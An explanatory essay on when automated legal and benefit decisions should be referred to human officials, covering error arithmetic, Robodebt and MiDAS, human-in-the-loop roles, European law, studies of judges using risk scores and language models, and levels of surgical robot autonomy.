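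A single figure for *L* is too simple. A tenant wrongly refused £1,000 of rent money may lose her home, whereas a council that wrongly pays out £1,000 loses only the money. The council should therefore refer doubtful refusals more readily than doubtful awards. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* also recommends separate thresholds for different answers, because it shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when the machine's probabilities are wrong.

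The machine's probabilities are most likely to be wrong for cases unlike any in its training data, and many of those cases should go to a person. Soen and colleagues note that simple confidence thresholds can also fail when the experts are specialised. An official who has dealt with couples for twenty years has a different *h* from a new recruit, so the best choice depends on who is working that day.

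The formula also applies only if a decision can be wrong. Two careful tribunals could reach opposite answers about Mr P, so nobody can say what *m* is for his case. A council could still count mistakes that don't depend on the final answer, such as overlooking a document or applying a repealed regulation.

### A filter on 10,000 claims

In this invented example, a council receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are hard. The machine is wrong in 1 per cent of the easy claims and 30 per cent of the hard ones. Officials are wrong in 3 per cent of the easy claims, mostly through slips, and 15 per cent of the hard ones.

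The council can expect 9,500 × 1% + 500 × 30% = 245 errors if the machine decides every claim, and 9,500 × 3% + 500 × 15% = 360 if officials do. Suppose instead that a filter refers 80 per cent of the hard claims and 5 per cent of the easy ones to officials.

| Claims | Number | Who decides | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, not referred | 9,025 | Machine | 1% | 90.25 |
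| Easy, referred | 475 | Official | 3% | 14.25 |
| Hard, not referred | 100 | Machine | 30% | 30 |
| Hard, referred | 400 | Official | 15% | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | | | 194.5 |

The combination does better than either the machine or the officials alone. It makes 50.5 fewer errors than the machine alone and requires 875 reviews. At the costs above, the council spends £35,000 on reviews and avoids errors that would have cost £50,500.

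The filter refers only one easy claim in twenty, but easy claims outnumber hard ones nineteen to one, so more than half of the referred claims are easy. An official who works through them will find that most look routine, and she may start to expect that of every file.

Human review reduces errors only if the council refers the right claims. If it picked 875 claims at random, it could expect about 255 errors, ten more than with no reviews, because most of those claims would be easy and the machine decides easy claims better. A perfect filter would refer only the 500 hard claims and leave 170 errors.

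The benefit also disappears if the officials always agree with the machine instead of using their own judgement. The errors return to 245, and the council has spent £35,000 on reviews that corrected nothing. People sometimes accept a machine's answer too readily, and a council can't tell from the number of reviews whether this is happening.

Even if the officials are diligent, the filter's success rate can be misleading. Suppose the machine is wrong in 20 per cent of the 400 hard claims that the filter catches and 70 per cent of the 100 that it misses. That makes 150 errors in 500 claims, so the machine's error rate on hard claims is still 30 per cent, and the filter still catches 80 per cent of those claims. But the council can now expect 234.5 errors instead of 194.5. Most of the improvement has gone, because the filter catches the claims that the machine would have handled fairly well.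 A filter that relies on the machine's own confidence could easily behave like this, since it would miss the claims in which the machine was confident and wrong.

### How many cases are hard

In the example, 5 per cent of claims were hard. If the share were 20 per cent and the error rates stayed the same, the machine alone would make 680 errors and officials alone would make 540. They would make the same number of errors if about 12 per cent of claims were hard. A council considering automation therefore needs to know roughly what share of its claims are hard, as well as how often the machine is wrong overall.

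*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) describes the evidence on how many cases are hard as thin. Judges tend to say that few of their cases are hard. Economic models of litigation predict the opposite, because people with an easy case should settle before it reaches a judge. All the evidence reviewed comes from appeal courts. A benefit office receives every claim, including the many that nobody would dispute, so its share of hard cases is presumably much lower than an appeal court's, though this is a guess.

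Researchers who need examples of hard questions often look for disagreement among judges. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used 15 appeals, five from each of three jurisdictions, in which at least one judge had dissented. A dissent is good evidence that a case was hard, but unanimity is weaker evidence that a case was easy, because judges may have private doubts and still sign a joint opinion. Fischman showed in an earlier study that dissent rates don't reveal the share of easy cases.

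A benefit office could roughly estimate its share of hard claims by having two officials independently decide the same few hundred files and counting their disagreements, leaving out those caused by simple mistakes. The disputed files could also help train a filter for hard claims. The officials would still agree on claims that are easy for people but difficult for the machine, so the office would also have to compare their answers with the machine's.

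### Excluding decisions by statute

A legislature can do some of the sorting itself by deciding which types of decision a machine may make. Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, as printed in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision authorises it and there is neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor room for assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). Germany's public broadcasters have such an authorisation for broadcasting fee notices. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* repeats the condition that the notice must leave no discretion or room for assessment.

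A rule of this kind is public and doesn't depend on a filter that might miss a file. If it applied to Ms Hale, no program could decide by itself whether to recover her overpayment, because the council has discretion over that. But the rule would also prevent a program from writing off a £2 overpayment, which is about as easy as a discretionary decision can be.

The condition excludes fewer hard questions than it seems to. In German law, an authority has room for assessment when a court must accept its judgement within certain limits, as with many exam marks. But courts usually review an official's reading of a vague term in full, which leaves no room for assessment. They proceed as if the term had a right answer, much as Dworkin would. A phrase as open as "living together as a married couple" could therefore meet the condition, even though two judges might well disagree about it.

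Section 35a also covers only fully automated decisions. If an official has to click "approve" on each one, the section doesn't apply, even if she approves one every ten seconds.

German tax and social security law use a different condition. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that authorities in these two fields may automate a decision unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. This condition depends on the facts of the case rather than the type of decision, so an official could handle a claim that looks easy but has an unusual history. But somebody has to notice the reason. One simple method would be to add a box to the claim form for unusual circumstances, and to send every form with writing in that box to an official. The program wouldn't have to understand what the claimant had written. This method would miss people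 who don't know that their circumstances are unusual, and it would refer some claims because of irrelevant comments.

### Warnings and drafts in court

Some Chinese courts have used AI to check judges' decisions against past cases. *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (Chesterman, Bennett Moses and Pagallo, 2023) describes systems that show a judge similar cases before she decides and give an "abnormal judgment warning" if her proposed result differs greatly from past data. Senior judges had previously reviewed judgments for consistency, but this was impractical and weakened the authority of the judge who had heard the case. The description of the warnings comes from a January 2019 news report, so the systems may have changed since.

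A warning like this could catch a sentence three times the usual length, or a decision based more on sympathy than on law. But it can't distinguish a mistake from a good reason to depart from earlier decisions. The first decision to compensate a mother who suffered shock at the hospital would be abnormal by definition. A refusal to let the ambulance into the park would match all the earlier refusals of vehicles and cause no warning. Gardner's program also compared a case with earlier examples, but it treated a conflict as a sign that lawyers could argue either way. The Chinese system treats an abnormal result as a possible mistake by the judge, and a judge who worries about her record may change a correct decision to avoid the warning.

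Other courts choose a category of similar claims and have a machine write first drafts. *Učinkovitost algoritama u pravosuđu pravno i moralno upitna*, an article in the Croatian magazine Mreža, describes Frauke, a system that a Frankfurt court tested on claims by air passengers. Frauke analyses earlier cases and judgments and produces a structured draft, which a judge edits and completes. Taiwan has tested a tool that drafts whole judgments, including the facts, reasoning and result, in drink-driving and fraud cases.

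When the system drafts decisions, every case still reaches a judge, who sorts the easy ones from the hard ones as she reads. Air passenger claims suit this method because European law fixes the compensation by distance, and thousands of claims are nearly identical. But the airline doesn't have to pay if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the delay, and this phrase is a standard rather than a fixed rule. A draft on a new kind of airport failure will look as finished as a draft on an ordinary late flight, so the judge has to notice the difference herself. The system saves less time if she reads every draft as carefully as she would have written it.

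Estonia sorts cases by the amount of money at stake. *Mreža* reports a partly automated procedure, supervised by officials, for claims of up to €7,000. The size of a claim is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a dispute over €300 can raise a new legal question and an unpaid invoice for a million euros may not. A limit still makes sense under the referral rule, because it keeps *L* small. But the harm from an error depends on who bears it, and €7,000 is a lot of money to many people.

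Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England, suggested in November 2024 that AI could save time and money on "mainly mechanical" decisions, such as the amount of a pension or benefit. He also asked for a debate about whether this would infringe human rights. *Mreža* objects that calling a case simple is already a human judgement, and that disputes that look routine often have serious consequences for the people involved. Ms Hale's claim supports the first part of this objection, because the calculation can't be done until the question about Mr Dunn is answered.

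### Robodebt

Two government programs show what can happen when an authority wrongly classifies a question as routine. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare agency compared the income people had reported for each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the figures didn't match, the agency asked the person to explain. If she didn't reply or couldn't produce old payslips, its system spread her annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

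Suppose Ms Tran earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and receives benefit from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing in those months. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and counts the resulting A$1,000 as her income for each one, including the 13 in which she had no work. It then calculates that she failed to report A$13,000 and has to pay back some of her benefit.

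The arithmetic is correct and involves no vague words, but the scheme wrongly treated annual records as enough to establish what Ms Tran earned in each fortnight. Her entitlement depended on her actual income in each fortnight, so an average couldn't establish the debt unless she had earned the same amount throughout. The scheme used a calculation where officials needed to find facts, and it passed the work of finding them to people like Ms Tran, some of whom had to look for payslips that were several years old.

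In November 2019, the government conceded in court that a debt based on income averaging alone was not valid. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a public inquiry with wide powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme started.

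The government refunded the money it had collected. It also paid A$112 million in compensation under the 2021 settlement, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. For nearly two years, it could accuse people of fraud and find them guilty without any official looking at the file. The usual trigger was a difference between what a claimant and her employer had reported. According to the claimants in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit over the system, MiDAS also spread a worker's earnings evenly over a period, much as the Australian system did.

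MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account she had stopped using when her benefit ended. If she didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. She had to repay the benefit and could face a penalty of four times that amount.

A difference between two records can show that one of them is wrong, but not who made the mistake or whether the claimant meant to deceive anyone. Fraud requires intent, which officials have to infer from what a person knew and did. Like the Australian scheme, MiDAS compared numbers to answer a question that needed evidence, but its conclusion was more serious because it included an accusation of dishonesty.

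The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and withdrew 20,965, or 93 per cent. By 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed that year to settle for $20 million.

A ban on automating discretionary decisions would probably not have stopped either scheme. Whether Ms Tran earned money in March and whether a claimant in Michigan meant to lie are questions of fact, so officials have no discretion over the answers. The German condition for tax and social security might have worked better, since having worked for only half the year is a good reason for an official to look at someone's file. But the agency would have had to recognise that reason, and both agencies had designed their systems assuming that the records were enough.

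### Relying on objections

Both systems did let people challenge the result. An authority can argue that this sorts cases efficiently, because the person affected knows more about her own circumstances than any filter can detect and will object if the result is wrong. This is sometimes true, as when a customer receives a bill he knows he owes. He has no reason to object, and no official needs to spend time on it.

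The method fails if people stay silent for other reasons, and those who most need a careful decision may be the least able to ask for one. A letter may go to an old address, or the person may not understand it. They may assume that a government computer is right, or have no records from four years ago to prove it wrong. Ms Hale was too ill to claim housing benefit between 1 April and 20 May. If the council had sent her a questionnaire on 2 April with a ten-day deadline, she would probably have missed that too.

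The invented council shows how large the gap can be. Suppose all 245 of the machine's errors go against claimants, one in five of those claimants objects, and officials correct every error they see. They correct 49 errors and leave 196, nearly the same total as with the filter under generous assumptions about the officials, but all 196 fall on people who did not object. If nobody with a correct decision objects, the council can also count silence as agreement and report that 99.5 per cent of its decisions went unchallenged.

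Robodebt and MiDAS went further and treated silence as evidence. An unanswered letter led to a debt in Australia and to a finding of fraud in Michigan. Because an unanswered letter leaves the facts as uncertain as they were before, a safer default would be to refer the case to an official, who could telephone the employer, although this costs more.

An authority can also have officials decide a small random sample of files from scratch, without seeing the machine's answers. Unlike a filter or an objection procedure, a sample doesn't depend on anyone recognising that a case is hard. It would do little for most of the people whose cases the machine gets wrong, because few of them would be in the sample. But if 93 per cent of MiDAS's findings were wrong, ten files would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the problem. The invented council would learn very little about an error rate of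 1 per cent from ten files. It would need several hundred, and officials who make fewer mistakes than the machine.

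## What a human in the loop does, and how well

Referring claims to officials helped the invented council only because the officials judged each file for themselves. Many laws and agencies require a person to take part in automated decisions on the assumption that the person will do the same.

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an individual decision that an algorithm also helps to make, such as an official who has to confirm each finding of fraud before the letter goes out. A human on the loop watches an automated process and can step in, but does not act in every decision. An example is a manager who checks the daily totals and can stop the letters if they suddenly triple. If nobody does either, people are out of the loop, as in Michigan for nearly two years.

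*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts as a human in the loop anyone who can change, approve or carry out a single decision, even someone who approves whatever appears on the screen. Crootof, Kaminski and Price adopt this definition because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they also call it misleading. People also choose the data, design the system and act on its results, and a law that covers only the last person in the chain misses the others. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how someone describes the task. A program can calculate the date from which Ms Hale's benefit runs with nobody in the loop, but if the task is to decide her late claim, the official who enters "good cause: yes" does most of the deciding.

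### Approving, deciding and hearing appeals

An official may approve every output, decide only the cases the machine refers, or hear appeals from people who object. Suppose the council can spare 50,000 minutes of officials' time a year for its 10,000 claims. If officials approve every decision, each claim gets five minutes. If they decide only the 875 claims the filter refers, each gets about 57 minutes, but the hard claims the filter misses get none. If they hear only the 49 objections, each gets about 17 hours, but the 196 people who received wrong decisions and never objected get no review.

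The official also starts each job with different information. When she approves outputs, she already has the machine's answer and can accept it with one click. A referred claim may reach her without an answer, so she has to form her own. On appeal, she has the original decision and the claimant's objections to it, which give her a specific reason to doubt it.

### Nine roles

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons for putting a person in the loop. The legal examples in this table are mostly invented.

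| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the result | An official finds that an employer's typing error caused a fraud finding |
| Resilience | Limit the damage from a breakdown | A manager stops all letters after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons | A judge explains why she refused bail |
| Dignitary | Treat the person with respect | A parole board member listens to the prisoner |
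| Accountability | Make someone answerable | A named official signs the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | An agency adds a signature after a scandal |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A clerk has to confirm each repayment demand |
| Warm body | Protect a job | A profession insists on keeping its members involved |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A clerk turns a claimant's story into answers on a form |

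The corrective role includes three tasks. One is to correct plain mistakes, such as the false accusations in Michigan. Another is to adjust a general result to fit unusual circumstances, as American federal judges do when they depart from the sentencing guidelines. The third is to correct bias. Facial recognition has made more errors with Black women than with white men, which may be why lawmakers in Europe and Colorado want a person to verify its matches.

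The roles also require different powers. An official who corrects errors must be able to change the result. One who gives honest reasons for a decision needs to know how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. A person whose only purpose is to take the blame needs neither. Crootof and colleagues call this person a "moral crumple zone", a term they borrow from the researcher M. C. Elish. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but this person protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it. An official who has to approve 300 fraud findings a day could easily end up in this position.

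People can also argue for keeping a human in the loop to fill one role when they want that human for another. For example, a profession that fears for its jobs has an obvious motive to say that its members catch errors. If the concern were accuracy, a better algorithm might serve the public more cheaply.

The public also cares about fairness. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw a machine's decisions as less fair than a human judge's, and having a human review the machine's recommendation closed at least part of the gap. This is a benefit if the reviewer does her job. But the participants judged a description of a procedure, so a reviewer who approves everything might reassure the public just as well.

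### The MABA-MABA trap

Machines are better at repetition and consistency, and people are better at context, but adding a person to a machine does not necessarily combine the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call the assumption that it does the MABA-MABA trap, after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A legislator who worries that a machine can't handle unusual cases falls into the trap by adding a person without asking how the two will perform together.

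A human and an automated system together can fail in ways that neither would alone. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* distrusted its new navigation system, which had been making errors, and ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The crew thought they had lost the steering, the ship hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later installed a modified version of the system on more ships.

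A simple calculation shows how a competent reviewer can make a good system worse. Let *m* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that she changes by mistake. After her review, the error rate is

*m*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *m*)*s*,

so she improves the results only if *c* × *m* is greater than *s* × (1 − *m*). Suppose an official corrects 60 per cent of the machine's errors and spoils 2 per cent of its correct answers.

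| 1,000 claims | Machine's errors | She corrects | She spoils | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 300 | 180 | 14 | 134 |
| Easy | 10 | 6 | About 20 | About 24 |

The same official, working equally well, removes more than half of the errors in the hard claims but more than doubles the number in the easy ones. Her review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when the machine is wrong in about 3 per cent of claims. In practice, her skill would probably decline over a long run of correct answers from the machine.

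### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Such decisions are allowed when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

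Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation has a reason to put someone at the end of the process. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the article this way in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit-scoring agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, a council that nearly always followed a fraud score probably could not avoid Article 22 by having an official sign the letters. But "draws strongly" is a standard, so somebody still has to decide how often an official must disagree with a score before her own judgement counts.

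The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of their first compromise text left the change out. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), the package was still before the Council and the European Parliament in mid-July, so Article 22 had not changed by then.

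Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and helping judges apply the law.

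These duties do not apply yet. On 7 May 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to amend the Act, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports, and the amendments have since become law. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in benefits and courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

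Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for not specifying the overseer's purpose. The stated aim of oversight was to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which mixes correcting errors with protecting dignity. The final Article 14 keeps that aim, so an authority could train its officials, give them a stop button and still not know whether to judge them by the errors they catch or by how they treat claimants.

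### Judges who delegate

Courts have had to consider the same problem among judges. In South Africa, a divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ruled against him, and later ordered that the children stay at their school while he tried to appeal. The father's lawyers then found that the judgment containing that order cited a nonexistent case, gave wrong references for others, and attributed passages to cases that did not contain them. A court researcher and a senior librarian confirmed the discrepancies.

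In *FJL v TGO* (2026), all three appeal judges in the High Court of South Africa dismissed the father's appeal, but they differed over the faulty citations. Two thought the order was correct and declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, though she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She wrote that if the true decision-maker had been a machine, the father would have lost his constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She therefore considered the question afresh, using real cases, and agreed with the order.

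India's Supreme Court took a stricter view on 2 July 2026, in a case that Opperman quotes. It held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if they had no effect on the result. On that view, the children's order would have had to be set aside even though all three judges thought it right. The disagreement is about the judge's role. A correct order can stand if her role is only corrective, but not if she must also give reasons that the parties can check and has relied on invented authorities.

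Opperman's search found no reported case from Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had let AI determine the outcome. Judges there may use AI for summaries, research and drafting if they check the output and remain responsible. Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, called ChatGPT "jolly useful" after it summarised an area of law for him. South Africa has no guidelines yet, so Opperman's court refers its acting judges to the British guidance and to UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025.

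Courts had to distinguish help from delegation before AI was involved. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls writing the first draft of an arbitration award as a trainee lawyer in 1999. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed to the assistance and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgement. That test is sensible but hard to apply from outside, since an arbitrator who signs a draft unread may produce the same award as one who adopts it after careful thought. Invented cases can reveal that a draft wasn't properly checked. According to Milo, a court in Quebec reportedly set aside an arbitrator's award in 2026 after finding some, but a draft from a model that cites only real cases wouldn't contain this evidence.

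### Do reviewers catch errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that policymakers had largely ignored this bias. He reviewed more than forty policies that call for human oversight and found little reason to believe that people could do what the policies expected. As Crootof and colleagues summarise his findings, people approve outputs without examining them, lose skills they no longer practise, and depart from good advice in biased ways. It is also odd to ask people to supervise a system that an agency bought because it performs better than people.

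Green also objects that a promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. His review is good evidence that governments adopted these oversight policies without such proof. It doesn't measure how often officials working under the policies miss errors, and studies that do measure how well human reviewers perform have more mixed results.

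Most of those studies concern American risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the studies in *Man and Machine*. The scores are fairly simple. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors. They suit research because researchers can see whether a released defendant comes to court, whereas nobody can later observe whether Mr P and Ms P were really a couple.

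In controlled experiments, members of the public have usually given machine advice too little weight. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) had participants predict whether defendants would reoffend and then showed them an algorithm's prediction. Participants changed their answers in only 7 per cent of cases. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw a risk score predicted better than people who did not, but still did worse than the score alone. Their use of the score also affected high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

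Imai and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of such a score in a working court. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in a random subset of the 1,891 cases. Judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time when they received it, but they made about as many mistakes with it as without it, both in releasing people who went on to offend and in being too strict with people who did not. The result was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

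In a second analysis of the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) estimated that relying on the score alone would have led to more errors than the judges made, mostly by imposing cash bail unnecessarily. If the judges had simply followed the score, their results should have become worse. They seem to have resisted poor advice, though a trial of this size could miss a small effect.

The 70 per cent figure alone is weak evidence that the score influenced the judges. If they would have agreed with the score in 68 per cent of cases without seeing it, the advice changed hardly anything. An official who approves 99 per cent of a machine's outputs may be inattentive, or nearly all the outputs may be correct. An approval rate can't prove automation bias unless we also know how often the outputs were wrong.

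### When people overrule the machine

Judges often overrule risk scores, and not always for good reasons. Since 2003, Virginia has used a score to recommend some offenders for alternatives to prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that a defendant's age, job, marital status and race helped predict whether the judge would depart from the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. The score's influence declined over the years, contrary to the worry that judges would grow more dependent on it.

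Angelova and colleagues (2025) compared 62 judges with an algorithm and found that some of them did better than its recommendations. These judges seem to have made good use of details that the algorithm did not have. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating features or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges also used information from outside the algorithm's score, but used it less well. They were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although that did little to predict misconduct.

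Human review may reduce an automated system's errors and still leave the error rate high. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 per cent of MiDAS's fully automated fraud accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. Differences between the cases may explain some of that gap. The state later agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud, but that alone does not guarantee an error rate below 44 per cent.

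Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and conclude that this should ease fears of automation bias. That seems right for American judges deciding bail, who have high status and independence and see the defendant in person. An official with a daily target, a finished letter on her screen and no claimant in the room is in a much weaker position to overrule the machine. A risk score is also just a number, while a language model supplies reasons and citations that look like a colleague's work. In the Indian case, an appeal tribunal had already upheld the faulty decision before the Supreme Court set it aside.

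### Judges with a language model

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested a language model on a much larger scale. They built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and judgments, and randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. The first group received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

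Specific training made judges use the assistant about four times as much as the general course did. Districts with a larger share of these trained judges also resolved more cases. A district with the median share resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges' writing improved slightly on the researchers' measures.

The speed results are encouraging, but they don't measure how well the judges catch the assistant's errors. Appeal rates are a weak measure of error-catching, because the losing party may never learn that a cited case is false. The chat records are more informative, and they show that trained judges asked for more summaries and improvements to their own text, and asked fewer open-ended legal questions. A judge can compare a polished paragraph with her own draft in a minute, but checking an answer to a legal question may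 take an afternoon. The training therefore seems to have worked partly by moving judges towards tasks where errors are easier to see, which may be more reliable than urging them to be vigilant.

### Conditions that may help

A reviewer can find an error only if she has something to compare the output with. The father's lawyers in Johannesburg had the law reports and a strong motive to check them, while a benefit official who sees only the machine's summary has neither. Angelova and colleagues' results support giving reviewers independent evidence, but the study compared judges who already differed in skill, so it doesn't show that the same evidence would improve a weak judge.

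*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool designed to help court staff review requests for default judgment in debt cases. A company that bought a debt can make such a request when the person it sues doesn't respond, and staff then have to check that its papers meet the law's requirements. The tool gives a separate recommendation on each requirement, with the supporting passage or table from the file, and flags the requests most likely to contain errors. This suits cases where the defendant is silent, because nobody else will point out a missing document. But the tool can quote only what it found, so staff would still have to search the file for any page it missed.

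The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has each side confirm the machine's summary of its case. According to Milo, a human arbitrator then reviews the draft award and makes the final decision. The parties know the facts better than the arbitrator does, so their review of the summaries should catch factual misunderstandings. It is less likely to catch legal errors that neither side notices.

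Another common proposal is for officials to form their own view before seeing the machine's output. Participants in a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did this, and kept their own answer 93 per cent of the time. Deciding first protects people from copying a machine's mistakes, but it makes them ignore good advice too. It also saves no work if officials do it for every claim. A council could more sensibly require it for referred claims and a random sample of the rest.

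Feedback appears to improve predictions. In a study by Dressel and Farid (2018), members of the public who learned after each case whether they had been right predicted reoffending fairly well. People did considerably worse in later studies that left this feedback out. However, this evidence compares separate studies, and the participants were making predictions rather than reviewing a machine's output. Officials also rarely receive such feedback, since they don't learn that they wrongly refused a claim if the claimant gives up.

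Warnings are easy to give but seem to do little. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing, provided they received written warnings about its limits. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested this kind of warning in an experiment and found only limited effects.

The case for giving reviewers more time and the authority to overrule rests mainly on reasoning and accident investigations. None of the trials above compared reviewers who had five minutes with reviewers who had an hour, or officials who could change a result with officials who could only comment on it. An experiment is hardly necessary to show that authority matters, because a clerk who can't enter a different answer in the computer can't correct anything. The benefit of more time is less certain, because an official with an hour for each file may read the evidence or may just approve the output and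 take on more files.

An authority could test its reviewers by placing files with known errors among their ordinary work, such as a payslip with the wrong year or an income averaged over months when the claimant had no job. It would have to count both the errors they caught and the correct outputs they changed, since whether the review does any good depends on both. This would work well for facts and arithmetic. In a case like that of Mr P and Ms P, nobody can plant a wrong answer, but the authority could leave a page of evidence out of the machine's summary and see whether the official opens the file.

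## How surgeons supervise robots

Most surgical robots move only when the surgeon moves them, so she usually has no machine decision to check, unlike an official who reviews an automated legal decision. A few robots carry out part of an operation themselves while a surgeon watches, and researchers have given robots more autonomy in operations on animals.

### Levels of autonomy

Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe a scale with six levels.

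| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | Copies her hand movements | Makes every movement | da Vinci |
| 1. Assistance | Guides or limits her movements | Keeps continuous control | Help with steering a flexible endoscope |
| 2. Task autonomy | Performs one task on command | Starts the task and watches | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
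| 3. Conditional autonomy | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan and watches | TSolution One, which mills bone |
| 4. High autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises | See below |
| 5. Full autonomy | Performs the whole operation | Nothing | None |

With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console, looks at a camera image from inside the patient, and moves hand controls that the robot's instruments follow. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to company figures cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

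A robot's appearance is a poor guide to its autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two operations in which humanoid robots stood at the table and removed the gallbladders of live pigs. A senior surgeon controlled the instruments from a console throughout, so this was remote manipulation too.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. It puts 42 at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none higher. Its scale has no level 0, so da Vinci counts as level 1. *Surgery 4.0* also puts remote manipulation at level 1, but it rates bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4. The sources agree fairly well about what each machine does, so asking what a machine does is safer than asking for its level.

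### Milling bone to a plan

Surgeons use the TSolution One robot in knee and hip operations. Its software first produces a plan for the patient's anatomy, which the surgeon must approve. In the operating room, she matches the plan to the position of the real bone, a step called registration. The robot then mills the bone for the implant while she watches the cutting tool and a monitor, and she intervenes if something looks wrong.

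The surgeon's approval covers the shape of the cut, but a good plan can still go wrong if the registration, which matches the plan to the patient's bone, is off. If the robot records the bone as two millimetres to the left of its real position, every cut will be in the wrong place even though it follows the plan. The surgeon therefore has to check the registration as well as the plan before milling starts, because removed bone can't be put back.

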